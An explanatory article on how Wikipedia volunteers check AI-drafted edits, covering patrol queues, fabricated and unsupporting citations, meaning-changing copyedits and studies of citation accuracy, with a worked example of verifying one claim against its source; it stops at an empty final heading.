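# Human review of AI-drafted edits to Wikipedia and other public encyclopedias

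## How edits to a public encyclopedia are published and checked

Human review of AI-drafted edits is the checking people do when a large language model (LLM) generated all or most of the wording of a change to an encyclopedia article. An LLM is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text on request. Most of this checking happens on Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia that volunteers write and the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation hosts. At the end of 2025, Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in 342 languages, about 7 million of them in English (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026, *Wikipedia at 25*). Its editors developed their checking procedures for text written by people, years before LLMs existed, and now use largely the same procedures on machine-drafted edits.

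With a few exceptions, anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and the change goes live without prior review, as *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes. Changes are checked afterwards, if at all. In a printed encyclopedia, by contrast, an editor approves each article before publication. Wikipedia's arrangement is workable because mistakes are easy to undo. The site keeps every earlier version of a page, and any editor can revert a change, which means restoring the earlier text.

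On German Wikipedia, most readers don't see a newcomer's change to any article until an editor with the right permission approves it. English Wikipedia uses a version of the same review software, called pending changes, only on selected articles. It also has a draft queue for new articles.

### One edit, from saving to cleanup

Suppose someone adds this sentence to an article on a small-town bridge, with a footnote to a local history book: "The bridge opened in 1932, and the county widened it in 1968 after a flood." It contains at least three claims, or statements of fact that a person can check separately: the opening year, the widening year, and the flood as the reason for the widening. The book might support any of them without supporting the rest.

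The person who saves an edit is the first who can check it. If an LLM wrote the text, that person is the drafter, who prompted the model and submitted its output. A careful drafter compares the text with the cited source before saving. The editing software doesn't require this, however, and the drafter may be the only person who ever reviews the text.

Once saved, the edit appears in a public list of recent changes. Volunteers called patrollers watch this list, compare the old text with the new, and leave the edit alone, repair it or revert it. Bots remove obvious vandalism faster than a person could. The bridge sentence would probably get past both. It is polite and plausible and has a footnote, so its wrong year would not look like damage to a patroller working quickly.

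If the edit had created a new article, Wikipedia's new pages patrol would have reviewed it instead. The patrol looks at every new article on the English edition, except those by authors whom the community trusts enough to exempt. Its first priority is to find serious problems such as attack pages, copyright violations and vandalism. A page need not be perfect to pass, "just not entirely unsuitable for inclusion", so a pass is little evidence that anyone has compared the article's claims with its sources. The patrol is also not always prompt. Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/STEM* (2026), a bot-compiled list, showed 603 science and technology articles still awaiting review on 25 March 2026, including one from the previous September.

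Newer editors can instead write a draft and submit it to Articles for Creation, the English edition's draft queue, where an experienced editor reads it before it becomes an article. The reviewer has three formal options, which Samwalton9-WMF (2025), in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process*, sets out on the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker:

- Accept the draft, which moves it into the encyclopedia.
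- Decline it, giving a reason, so that the author can fix the problem and submit again.
- Reject it, when the subject is clearly unfit for Wikipedia, which prevents resubmission.

Administrators can also delete a draft at any stage, for example because it attacks someone, and they delete drafts that nobody has edited for six months.

Samwalton9-WMF, a foundation staff member, looked into the queue because of concern that AI-generated drafts were burdening reviewers. Monthly submissions in 2025 were about 23% above the earlier average, and reviews rose by about 25%. Part of the rise came from authors resubmitting drafts, since the number of separate drafts grew by only about 13%. Whether LLMs caused any of this is unclear. An earlier analysis of the foundation's data found no notable increase in submissions since May and was inconclusive. The later count relied on edit summaries, the short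 notes that accompany edits, which capture most submissions but not all.

Watchlists provide a slower check on the bridge article. Any editor can add an article to a personal watchlist, which shows each new change to it. Someone watching the bridge article may know the town and own the book. That person is far better able than a patroller to notice that the account of the flood is wrong, but an obscure article may have no active watchers.

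The last chance to catch an error comes months or years later, when a cleanup volunteer works through old articles. Suppose this volunteer borrows the local history and finds both years in it but no flood. The claim about the flood has then failed verification, which means that the cited source exists but does not contain the claim. The volunteer can delete the claim or mark it with a "failed verification" tag. This is a maintenance tag, a visible notice of a problem for readers and other editors. The much better known "citation needed" tag marks a statement with no source.

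Editors who tag a problem leave it for someone else to fix, so tags accumulate. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 English Wikipedia articles contained at least one "citation needed" tag as of September 2025. Such a backlog can shrink when people organise. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper run by Wikipedia's editors, announced a March 2026 drive with over 120 participants to find sources for articles that had none. Editors had tagged over 314,000 articles as unsourced fifteen years earlier, and only about 39,000 remained. This progress is impressive, but missing footnotes are an easier problem than footnotes that don't support their sentences, which editors can find only by reading the source.

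### Why a true statement still needs a source

All these people apply the standard of verifiability. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, in its 2024 wording, requires that readers be able to check that the information in an article comes from a reliable published source. Quotations, contentious statements about living people, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge need an inline citation, which is a reference placed at the material it supports. The source must state the information explicitly. Even a reliable history of the county's roads can't support a claim about the flood if it never mentions the flood.

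The rule applies even to an editor who is certain of being right. A retired engineer who worked on the 1968 widening may know why the county paid for it. But a reader cannot know that an engineer wrote the sentence, and the next editor cannot tell the engineer from an equally confident stranger who is wrong. A published source lets both of them check the sentence. It also shortens arguments. *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by a Wikipedia editor, defends the principle on the ground that contributors need not fight over what each of them believes, because they can refer the question to third parties they trust to establish the facts.

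The same essay includes the objection that the third parties may be wrong too. Wikipedia's rules partly address this by requiring editors to present both sides where good sources disagree and to support a surprising claim with several strong sources. Even so, a reviewer who checks the bridge sentence against the local history establishes only whether the history supports it, not whether it is true. This kind of check can reject a true claim or approve a false one, but someone who knows nothing about bridges can do it.

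Whoever adds or restores a claim must show that it is verifiable. In practice, providing a footnote meets much of that requirement. Once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who later removes the material has to name a specific problem, such as the source not supporting the claim, which they can only find by reading the source. When people wrote their own footnotes, they had usually spent some effort too. An LLM can produce a sentence and its footnote in seconds, but checking them takes a reviewer as long as before.

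### Where a language model comes in

Drafters can use a model at several points in this process, and the reviewer's job differs at each. A drafter may ask for an entire article, which gives a new page patroller or draft reviewer dozens of claims to check at once. Or the drafter may ask for one paragraph and paste it into an existing article. Neither of those reviewers checks that paragraph, and only the recent-changes patrol and the article's watchers are likely to see it.

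A model asked only to copyedit an article may slightly change what a sentence claims while keeping its original footnote. A reviewer therefore has to compare the two versions for changes of meaning, which is tedious when the model has edited every line.

Since 2025, editors on Korean Wikipedia have been able to translate articles with WikiVault, an LLM-based tool that one of them developed. A user picks an English article, and the tool displays it beside a Korean version with the links, citations and templates carried across. The user can correct the Korean text and then publish it directly. To review such a page fully, someone must check that the Korean matches the English and that the English matches its sources, because an accurate translation repeats any unsupported claims in the original. WikiVault can also write short new drafts from sources it finds through Google Search, and Song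 and colleagues explain that it leaves the editor to verify those sources.

Finally, a model may only suggest an edit, which a person accepts or rejects. English Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline allows only this route, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may accept a model's refinements to their own writing, after human review, if the model adds no content. Suggestions may also become more common. According to Datta (2026), in *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*, the Wikimedia Foundation plans to show new editors inline suggestions as they edit, though Datta does not describe these as AI.

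Reviewers often cannot tell which of these things has happened, or whether a model played any part. WikiVault labels its edits in the page history, but text that a drafter copies from a general-purpose chatbot has no label. Song and colleagues note that LLM use on Wikipedia is typically invisible in the revision history, although estimates from AI-text detectors point to a growing share of machine-written text among new articles. Reviewers may also have no human drafter to ask. Adair reports that in early March 2026 a suspected bot named TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages.

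### Who does the checking

Nearly all the reviewers are unpaid. Seets and colleagues report that Wikipedia received 5.7 edits a second across all languages in 2024, or roughly half a million a day. Approved bots made nearly 40% of them, doing chores such as fixing links and updating statistics, and people made the remaining 300,000 or so a day. The English edition alone gains around 500 new articles daily.

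The number of people available to check edits depends on what counts as active. Seets and colleagues report more than 600,000 active users, 45% of them on English Wikipedia, counting anyone who made at least one edit in the past 30 days. For December 2024, Baigutanova and colleagues list 122,379 active users on the English edition, 17,728 on the French and 5,329 on the Persian. Their English figure is less than half of what Seets and colleagues' figures imply, so these totals are rough. A stricter threshold is more informative. According to Wikipedia's statistics page for May 2026, 37,167 people had made more than five edits to the English edition in the previous month. That is about one person for every 190 articles, and many of them will have been writing rather than checking.

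Within that group, a small number of people do a large share of the work. The 100 most prolific editors of English Wikipedia have together made over 63 million edits, according to Sherwood News' *Wikipedia*. Draft review is similarly concentrated. Wikify's *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC* followed 1,009 drafts from late 2025 and counted 219 reviewers. More than half of them reviewed a single draft, while 11 people handled about 40% of the sample. The agency behind the study works for companies that want Wikipedia articles, so it has an interest in how the queue looks, and it left out drafts that failed an initial screening, but a simple count of who reviewed what should still be reliable.

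Recruitment has been weak for some time. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025), Wikimedia staff recorded a 20% fall in new active editors between 2019 and 2024, followed by slight growth in mid-2025. Henner's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%. Henner once chaired the foundation's board, but this is a personal essay written with an LLM's help, and its figures deserve more caution than the staff's. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports university courses where students write for Wikipedia, estimates in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) that it accounts for about 19% of the English edition's new active editors.

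### Fluent prose as a sign of care

Public encyclopedias receive too many edits for their few regular reviewers to open every source. Editors have always had to decide quickly whose work needs a closer look, and they used the quality of the writing as one guide. Good encyclopedic prose took effort to produce, so a stranger who wrote coherently, in the right neutral tone and with some evident knowledge of the subject, had probably put in time and therefore had probably read the sources. This guide was useful but imperfect, since hoaxers and publicists can write well and a conscientious contributor may write badly.

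LLMs have removed most of that effort. *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (Wiki Education, 2026) recounts a panel on 2 September 2026 at which Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer and a longtime Wikipedia editor, called the resulting loss of trust the most significant change that generative AI has brought to Wikipedia. Ross said models are so good at producing plausible text that it "really breaks down those signals that Wikipedia editors rely on". Ross gave the example of people who want to advertise a product or a cause, who once had to work at imitating Wikipedia's neutral style and can now generate large amounts of text in that style on request.

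This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but Song and colleagues reach the same view from the research literature, and they include structure and apparent sourcing among the signals that no longer help. The old shortcut may sometimes mislead reviewers. An editor who has read the local history carefully but writes awkward English can now look like a worse risk than one who has read nothing and pasted in a model's paragraph.

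Ross told the panel that models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but when they fail, it is usually because the cited source does not support the particular claim. A patroller cannot detect that problem in the sentence about the bridge without reading the book.

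## What goes wrong in machine-drafted edits

Unsupported claims are one of several problems in machine-drafted edits. Many known examples come from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia volunteers who have looked for machine-written text since December 2023, and from its advice page, *Signs of AI writing*.

### Footnotes that don't support the text

A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist. In August 2025, an editor added a sentence to the article on The Original Pancake Kitchen, a restaurant in Adelaide, saying that ABC News had mentioned the restaurant in coverage of nearby incidents. The source it cited did not exist. The article on Leninist historiography once had a list of invented sources in Russian and Hungarian.

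Fabrications are fairly easy to prove, because a reviewer can search for the title or try the link, but some are better disguised. *Signs of AI writing* reproduces two references that ChatGPT gave for Ohm's law, each with a DOI, the permanent identifier of a journal article. Both DOIs lead to other articles, and one of the supposed authors had died over thirty years before the publication date. A reviewer still has to check. An article called Amberlihisar, created in January 2023, passed review at Articles for Creation, and nobody discovered until December that its subject was fictional.

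Failed verification is more common than fabrication. One passage on the advice page describes how traditionalists appeal to Edmund Burke's notion of "prescription" and cites page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative*. A search for Burke's name in an online copy finds nothing, although a book on American conservatism would be expected to mention him.

A model may also cite a real source about another subject. The article on *Estola albosignata*, a Brazilian beetle, once contained machine-written paragraphs with footnotes to German and French publications. WikiProject AI Cleanup found that the publications existed but were completely off-topic. The French one discussed a genus of crabs. The problem would have been obvious to anyone who read French, but many reviewers of English articles can't read it.

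An irrelevant citation does not prove that a model wrote the text. In The Signpost's *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited* (2026), an editor blamed ChatGPT for hundreds of absurd references to PubMed, a database of medical papers. One was a study of rat livers, cited in the list of Disney television films. Other editors replied that this citation had been there since 2020. The usual cause was a flaw in VisualEditor, Wikipedia's editing screen that works like a word processor, which led people to cite papers with low PubMed numbers by accident. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* advises editors to find the edit that added a suspicious passage, because text from before 2023 is almost never machine-written.

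But models can produce the same symptom. In the article on cognitive orthotics, a chatbot's third reference apparently became a link to PubMed paper number 3, which is about an enzyme. The drafter turned the link into a neatly formatted citation without checking it.

Other additions have no source, and often they are comments added to a sourced fact. A June 2023 edit to the article on Douéra, in Algeria, gave the town's census population and added that this created "a lively community within its borders", a claim that census data can't support. Newer chatbots that search the web may attribute such a comment to a named critic or publication, whether or not that source said anything similar. People also leave many statements unsourced, as the "citation needed" tags counted by Baigutanova and colleagues show.

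### Copyedits that change the meaning

English Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline allows some LLM copyedits but warns that LLMs "can go beyond what you ask of them" and change the text so that the cited sources no longer support it (quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026).

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared how students and language models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021. They gave three models the first drafts and an expert's feedback on each, with instructions ranging from a general revision to grammar corrections only. They then compared the models' revisions with the students' own using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and the change was significant even when the instruction was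 to correct only the grammar.

One student wrote that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, since their perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the student's reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped "perhaps", stating that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

The feedback the models received included requests for content changes, so this test did not measure copyediting alone. Opinion essays may also lead to more rewriting than encyclopedia articles do. Still, a single reversal of this kind in a Wikipedia article would leave a footnote citing a source that contradicts the claim.

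### Slanted wording

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to avoid judgemental language and not to state opinions as facts. Models often break this policy by writing like a travel brochure. For example, a June 2023 edit placed the Ethiopian town of Alamata "within the breathtaking region of Gonder".

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether models do better when given Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They used sentences that Wikipedia editors had revised for neutrality between 2004 and 2019, pairing each biased version with its corrected one. They first asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium each to label a balanced set of 300 sentences as biased or neutral, using six different prompts. Some prompts included the policy's text or examples of editors' decisions.

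The models' best accuracy at identifying biased sentences was about 64% and the average was 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Including the policy made no significant difference. The models seemed to react to strong words. For example, they marked a sentence as biased when it only reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. GPT-3.5 labelled too many sentences as biased, and Mistral Medium labelled too few. The task is hard for people too. In an earlier study, crowdworkers identified the biased word in a sentence only 37% of the time.

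GPT-4 then rewrote 200 of the biased sentences under four different prompts. On average, it removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also taken out. The editors changed about four words per sentence, mostly by deleting, while GPT-4 changed about fourteen and added more than it deleted. When told to change only what was necessary, GPT-4 made fewer removals that the editors hadn't made, but it also missed more of the ones they had. With the simpler of the two prompting methods, the share of its removals that matched the editors' rose from 37% to 47%, while the share of the editors' removals that it also made fell from 77% to 67%.

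Some of the extra words introduced new problems. An editor had cut "noted" from a mention of "the noted photographer Mathew Brady". One GPT-4 version described Brady as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is just as flattering and longer. In another case, the editor replaced only the word "unfortunately" in a sentence saying that residents of Java rarely used a certain language, especially because they thought it out of date. A GPT-4 version described the language as "less commonly" used and attributed this to changing linguistic preferences, which changed the claims about how much the language was used and why.

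GPT-4 did not always do worse than the editors. An editor changed an article's statement that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions to "treats", while one GPT-4 version said "claims to treat". Ashkinaze and colleagues also showed 147 crowdworkers pairs of rewrites without saying who had made them. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time, but they were more like Wikipedia's readers than its editors, and they were not checking sources. A small check by the researchers suggested that GPT-4 was mostly adding unnecessary words rather than new facts, though a reviewer would still have to read the additions to know.

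The models in this study are old, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to current ones. The tendency to rewrite more than necessary seems to have persisted, since Abdulhai and colleagues found it in more recent models.

### Omission

Checking every claim in a draft will not show a reviewer what is missing. According to *Signs of AI writing*, models tend to replace specific and unusual facts with general praise, so that the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry".

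In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much AI-written articles leave out. They chose 100 Wikipedia articles from 2025 that had reached Good Article status, which requires a volunteer to review the article against quality criteria. They then asked research agents (LLM systems that search the web and write cited reports) to write about the same subjects without consulting Wikipedia. Even the agent with the widest coverage included 31% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles. On parasitic ants, the agents gave general definitions but missed precise figures such as gene counts.

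I would not read 31% as meaning that 69% of the necessary facts were missing.

People consult encyclopedias for details like the missing gene counts, though two good articles on the same subject can include different facts.

### Wiki Education's audit of 178 articles

Wiki Education has measured how often two of these errors occur in articles from its own programs. In 2025 its staff used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or about 6%. None of the flagged articles predated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the percentage flagged rose each term after that. About half the staff then spent a month that summer checking the text of the 178 articles.

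Invented sources were less common than expected, appearing in only 7% of the articles, or about a dozen. Failed verification, where the cited source doesn't support the claim, was a much bigger problem and affected more than two-thirds of the articles. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

The cleanup probably took far more time than the participants had spent writing. Staff moved recent work back to participants' practice pages, cut some articles down to short stubs and proposed others for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of those proposals, so even experienced people disagreed about what to do with such text. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports that editors have found the same fault in paid translations.

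### Why a quick read misses these errors

Most of the edits that Wiki Education reverted had seemed acceptable on a cursory review, because the things a reviewer can check quickly are usually correct. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured this in cited reports that 14 models wrote in answer to 130 research questions. Software retrieved each cited page, and another model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

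For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked, and 81% to 96% of the cited pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Finding that a footnote links to a page on the right subject therefore tells a reviewer little about whether the page supports the claim.

Checking a claim against its source takes longer when the claim is false, because a reviewer who finds the flood on page 40 of the local history can stop there, but one who doesn't find it has to read to the end. Many reviewers never open the source, which is presumably why the material about rat livers stayed among the Disney films for years.

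### How often ordinary Wikipedia text fails

Failed verification is older than LLMs. On the forum Hacker News, a reader of Wiki Education's findings objected that failed verification had always been rampant on Wikipedia, and that the staff had investigated only articles flagged as possible AI text. The objection is fair, because Wiki Education reported no equally strict check of even a sample of the other 2,900 articles, which newcomers had written in the same programs.

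The selection also favors text that a drafter pasted with few changes, because a detector is most likely to catch it. Someone who used a model but then rewrote and checked every sentence may not appear among the 178. The audit is therefore better evidence about newcomers' largely unedited chatbot text than about machine-drafted edits in general.

*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough baseline for ordinary articles. The study covered 1,485 English Wikipedia biographies, presumably written mostly by people. GPT-4o-mini split sentences into separate claims and compared each claim with its cited source. The sources did not support 26.5% of the cited claims in the body of the articles. In the introductions, which often have no footnotes, 19.3% of claims had no support in the rest of the article.

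The 26.5% may be too high because the researchers could use only freely available online sources. If a sentence cited both a web page and a printed book, the book's support would not count. But they suspected that support would be even lower if they could include every sentence that ought to have a citation. The judgements are also uncertain. When three of the researchers checked 160 claims by hand, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Articles on other subjects may differ from biographies.

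This baseline makes the audit's headline figure much less informative than it looks. Wiki Education counted articles, while Walden and colleagues counted claims, and Wiki Education's post does not give the number of bad sentences that made an article fail. Suppose one was enough. If each claim in an ordinary article has a 26.5% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, an article with ten cited claims has about a 95% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The biographies had about 66 cited claims each, so nearly all of them would fail, and a two-thirds failure rate would be a good result.

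The finding about sentences is much stronger evidence. If nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles, roughly half or more of the cited sentences across all the flagged articles probably had no support, compared with about a quarter of claims in the biographies. The methods differ too much to give an exact ratio, but the gap is large and hard to explain by strict checking alone.

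### Whether newer models do better

In July 2026 Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) repeated that chatbots frequently cite sources which do not contain the claim, but it gave no new error rate. The tests of research agents do give rates. Wang and colleagues had a model compare each statement with the page cited for it, with these results for the eight agents that cited sources regularly:

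| Agent | Statements that the cited page supports | Statements that the cited page contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 67.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 61.4% | 6.9% |
| Grok | 60.6% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 57.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.7% | 4.6% |
| Doubao | 37.1% | 4.7% |
| Perplexity | 28.3% | 3.0% |

Even the best agents left about a third of their statements without support. Most of these claims were missing from the cited page, and few were contradicted by it. Gemini improved a good deal between versions 2.5 and 3. But part of the variation comes from how the agents cite sources rather than how accurate they are. Wang and colleagues think Perplexity scored badly because it cites only some of what it retrieves. Paywalls also made some sources impossible to check.

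Onweller and colleagues found no steady improvement from one model version to the next. Cited pages supported 77% of the claims from Claude Opus 4.5 but 54% from its successor, Opus 4.6. The figure also fell from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4, although it rose between two versions of Claude Sonnet. The study's scoring is strict, because a claim fails if the judge is uncertain and a footnote at the end of a passage has to support every uncited sentence before it.

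Other tests have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a score of about 85% for STORM, a 2024 system that writes Wikipedia-style articles, and scores from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search in another evaluation. The tests differ too much for these figures to show a trend over time. AI systems also still invent sources. The same paper reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses that commercial models and research agents cite are fabricated.

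These results suggest that a good research agent now does better than the chatbots behind the flagged student articles, in which nearly every cited sentence often failed verification. Its best scores are close to the baseline for ordinary biographies, but the comparison is rough because the judges and scoring rules differed. Nobody has repeated the 2025 audit with newer models, so it is unknown whether unsupported claims have become rarer in the edits people actually submit.

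These tests also let the models choose their own sources. A careful drafter might instead give the model a few good sources and tell it to use no others, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Onweller and colleagues tested this. In the closest experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times a model could search or open pages. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine information from many pages. Working from a few sources may therefore help a lot, but even at the lowest limit, about one claim in five had no support on the cited page.

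## Checking a claim against its source

Wikipedia's advice on checking a claim against its source is spread across several policies and guides. In a full check, the reviewer splits the sentence into claims, confirms that the source exists, gets access to it, finds the passage, and decides how much of each claim the passage supports. The reviewer then judges whether the source is reliable for that claim, whether the article gives the claim fair weight, and whether the article copies the source's wording.

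This invented sentence about a small-town bridge can illustrate every step of the check: "The bridge opened in 1932, and the county widened it in 1968 after a flood." Suppose its only footnote cites page 112 of a local history, which is also invented.

### Splitting the sentence

A reviewer who doesn't separate the bridge sentence's three claims (the two years and the flood) will probably open the book, see the bridge and both years, and approve the sentence. Splitting the sentence makes small additions like "after a flood" easier to notice, though it doesn't show whether the source supports any of the claims.

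Real sentences can be harder to split into claims. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* discusses a sentence that says Soundgarden was one of the first grunge bands on a major label, having signed to A&M Records in 1989. A Wikimedia researcher counted four claims in it: the signing, its year, A&M's status as a major label, and the band's place among the first grunge bands to sign to one. Others might count three or five. The first fifty sentences in the sample averaged 4.5 claims each.

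A reviewer can split a claim too finely. An article about the signing might never mention that A&M is a major label, and the researcher suspected that many editors would accept other evidence for that part. A reviewer who required the one cited source to support every part would report many failures that no editor would bother to fix.

### Confirming that the source exists

Next, the reviewer looks up the book in a library catalogue, or the article by its DOI, and checks that the title, author and year belong to the same work. This catches fabricated citations. If the source doesn't exist, Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide tells editors to remove both the citation and the text that depends on it.

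One failed search for a cited source is weak evidence that it was fabricated, since people mistype titles and websites move. According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the cleanup volunteers, English Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting machine-generated pages requires editors to rule out such explanations first.

The local history is in the state library's catalogue. If the reviewer stopped here, all three claims about the bridge would pass, even though nobody has read any of the book yet.

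### Getting access to it

Many checks end here because the source is hard to get. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors should not reject reliable sources merely because they are expensive or difficult to access, so a reviewer can't delete the claim about the flood just because the book isn't online.

A reviewer who reads only the free abstract of a paywalled paper can usually tell whether the paper is on the right subject, but the figure or date in the claim may appear only in the full text. Active editors can read many paywalled collections free through the Wikipedia Library, some immediately and others after applying. They can also ask volunteers at WikiProject Resource Exchange to look something up.

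To check a **book without a page preview**, a reviewer needs a library or someone who owns a copy. A search inside the book may return a few words around "flood" without showing whether the passage is about the bridge. Page numbers save a lot of time. According to Wikipedia's page on citing sources, editors should give them along with the edition, because the numbering can change between editions.

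The reviewer can also ask the person who added the sentence to quote the passage that supports it. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to cite a source directly only if they have read it, so an editor who followed this rule should be able to provide the quotation. Someone who pasted in a model's citation may never have seen the source, and if they ask the model for the quotation, that will need checking too.

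**Sources in other languages** are acceptable on English Wikipedia, although editors prefer English ones of equal quality. In a dispute, an editor can ask for the relevant passage in the original language. Machine translation is usually enough to show that a source is on the wrong subject, like the French publication about crabs cited in an article on a beetle. It is less reliable when the claim depends on one word, for example whether a minister proposed or opposed a law.

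A **dead link** may once have led to a good source. Wikipedia advises editors to check whether the site is only temporarily down, then look for the page elsewhere on the site, and then for an archived copy from about the time the editor who cited the page read it. If the source also appeared in print, the citation can stay without the link. If it existed only online and nobody can find a copy or a replacement, editors should wait about two years after someone first marks the link as dead before removing the citation.

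Archived copies are becoming harder to rely on. In February 2026, English Wikipedia's editors decided to stop using archive.today, which the encyclopedia had cited almost 700,000 times. They had found evidence that the site's operator had altered saved pages (Mitchsavl, 2026, *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*).

The main alternative is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, but some publishers now block it because they fear that AI companies will use it to collect their articles. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s*, reports that 241 sites were blocking its crawler in April 2026. By June, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). This will make it harder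 to prove that a web citation is fabricated, because a real article from a site that blocks archiving may, like an invented address, have no archived copy.

Suppose the bridge reviewer borrows the local history from a library. The reviewer still has to check the claims against it, but without the book could only have left the sentence alone or trusted it. If reviewers routinely let claims stand when they can't get the source, errors will last longest in claims that cite the least accessible sources.

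### Finding the passage

On page 112, the local historian writes that the bridge opened in 1932 and that the county widened it in 1968. The page doesn't mention a flood, so the reviewer reads the pages around it and then finds an entry in the index for page 87. That page describes a 1967 flood that closed the town's mill, but it doesn't connect the flood with the bridge.

Looking beyond the cited page is worthwhile because the evidence for a claim can be scattered. In Walden and colleagues' study of biographies, some claims needed more than one sentence of evidence, and these were 8.7 sentences apart on average. Even careful readers disagree about which sentences count as evidence. When pairs of the researchers independently picked out the evidence for the same claims, the overlap between their choices scored only 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match.

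Sometimes part of the evidence is outside the text. If a newspaper reported that the county had finished the widening "last week", the reviewer would need the article's publication date to confirm the year.

Finding the relevant passage helps a reviewer catch sources on the wrong subject and citations to the wrong page. But a reviewer who stops after finding a passage about the bridge's widening still hasn't compared it with the three claims.

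### Deciding how much it supports

The passage supports both years but not the flood, so the sentence is only partly supported. The reviewer can delete "after a flood", look for another source for it, or tag those words as having failed verification. Deleting the whole sentence would remove two claims that readers can verify.

Partial support is easy to mistake for full support, especially when a writer has dropped a qualification. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Later authors often cited it as evidence that opioids are not addictive. Fewer than 20% of the citations included the fact that the letter covered only hospital patients. Someone checking one of the others would have found a real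 letter on the right subject with a sentence that seemed to support the claim.

A reviewer should also notice when the source's author hedges a claim or attributes it to somebody, and the article states it as fact.

There is no exact line between partial support and none. One sentence in the Wikimedia researcher's sample was about future space missions that might use paints made from radiation-resistant fungi. The source discussed such paints in connection with space travel, but the researcher found nothing in it about future missions and recorded the claim as unsupported. Another reviewer might reasonably have called it partially supported.

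#### Claims combined from two sources

Suppose the drafter replies by adding a second footnote, to a newspaper report of the 1967 flood. One source now confirms the flood and the other confirms the widening a year later, but neither writer says the flood was the reason for the widening. Wikipedia's policy forbids editors to combine sources to reach a new conclusion, so the claim about the reason still fails. A reviewer who only checks whether each fact appears in the footnotes will miss this.

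Editors may cite two sources for one sentence when each supports a separate part. This is common, but it makes checking harder. An editor who has tested software for the task notes in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* that existing tools can't handle such sentences. A person can read both sources, but must then work out which part each is meant to support. Some editors explain this in the footnote.

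#### One citation for several sentences

Editors often put one footnote at the end of a paragraph to cover everything before it. An editor's essay on Wikipedia about why most sentences should be cited illustrates the problem with three short sentences about the sun and the moon and one footnote after the last. A reader would assume that all three come from the cited book, but since anyone can edit the page, someone else may have added the middle one later. The reviewer has to check all three against the book, and may also need the page history to see who added each sentence.

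Editors often leave footnotes out of introductions and rely on the ones in the body, so a reviewer checking an introductory claim has to find the matching sentence in the body and check its source. Walden and colleagues could not trace 82% of introductory claims to a source in this way, because the matching sentences had no citations.

### Judging the source, the balance and the wording

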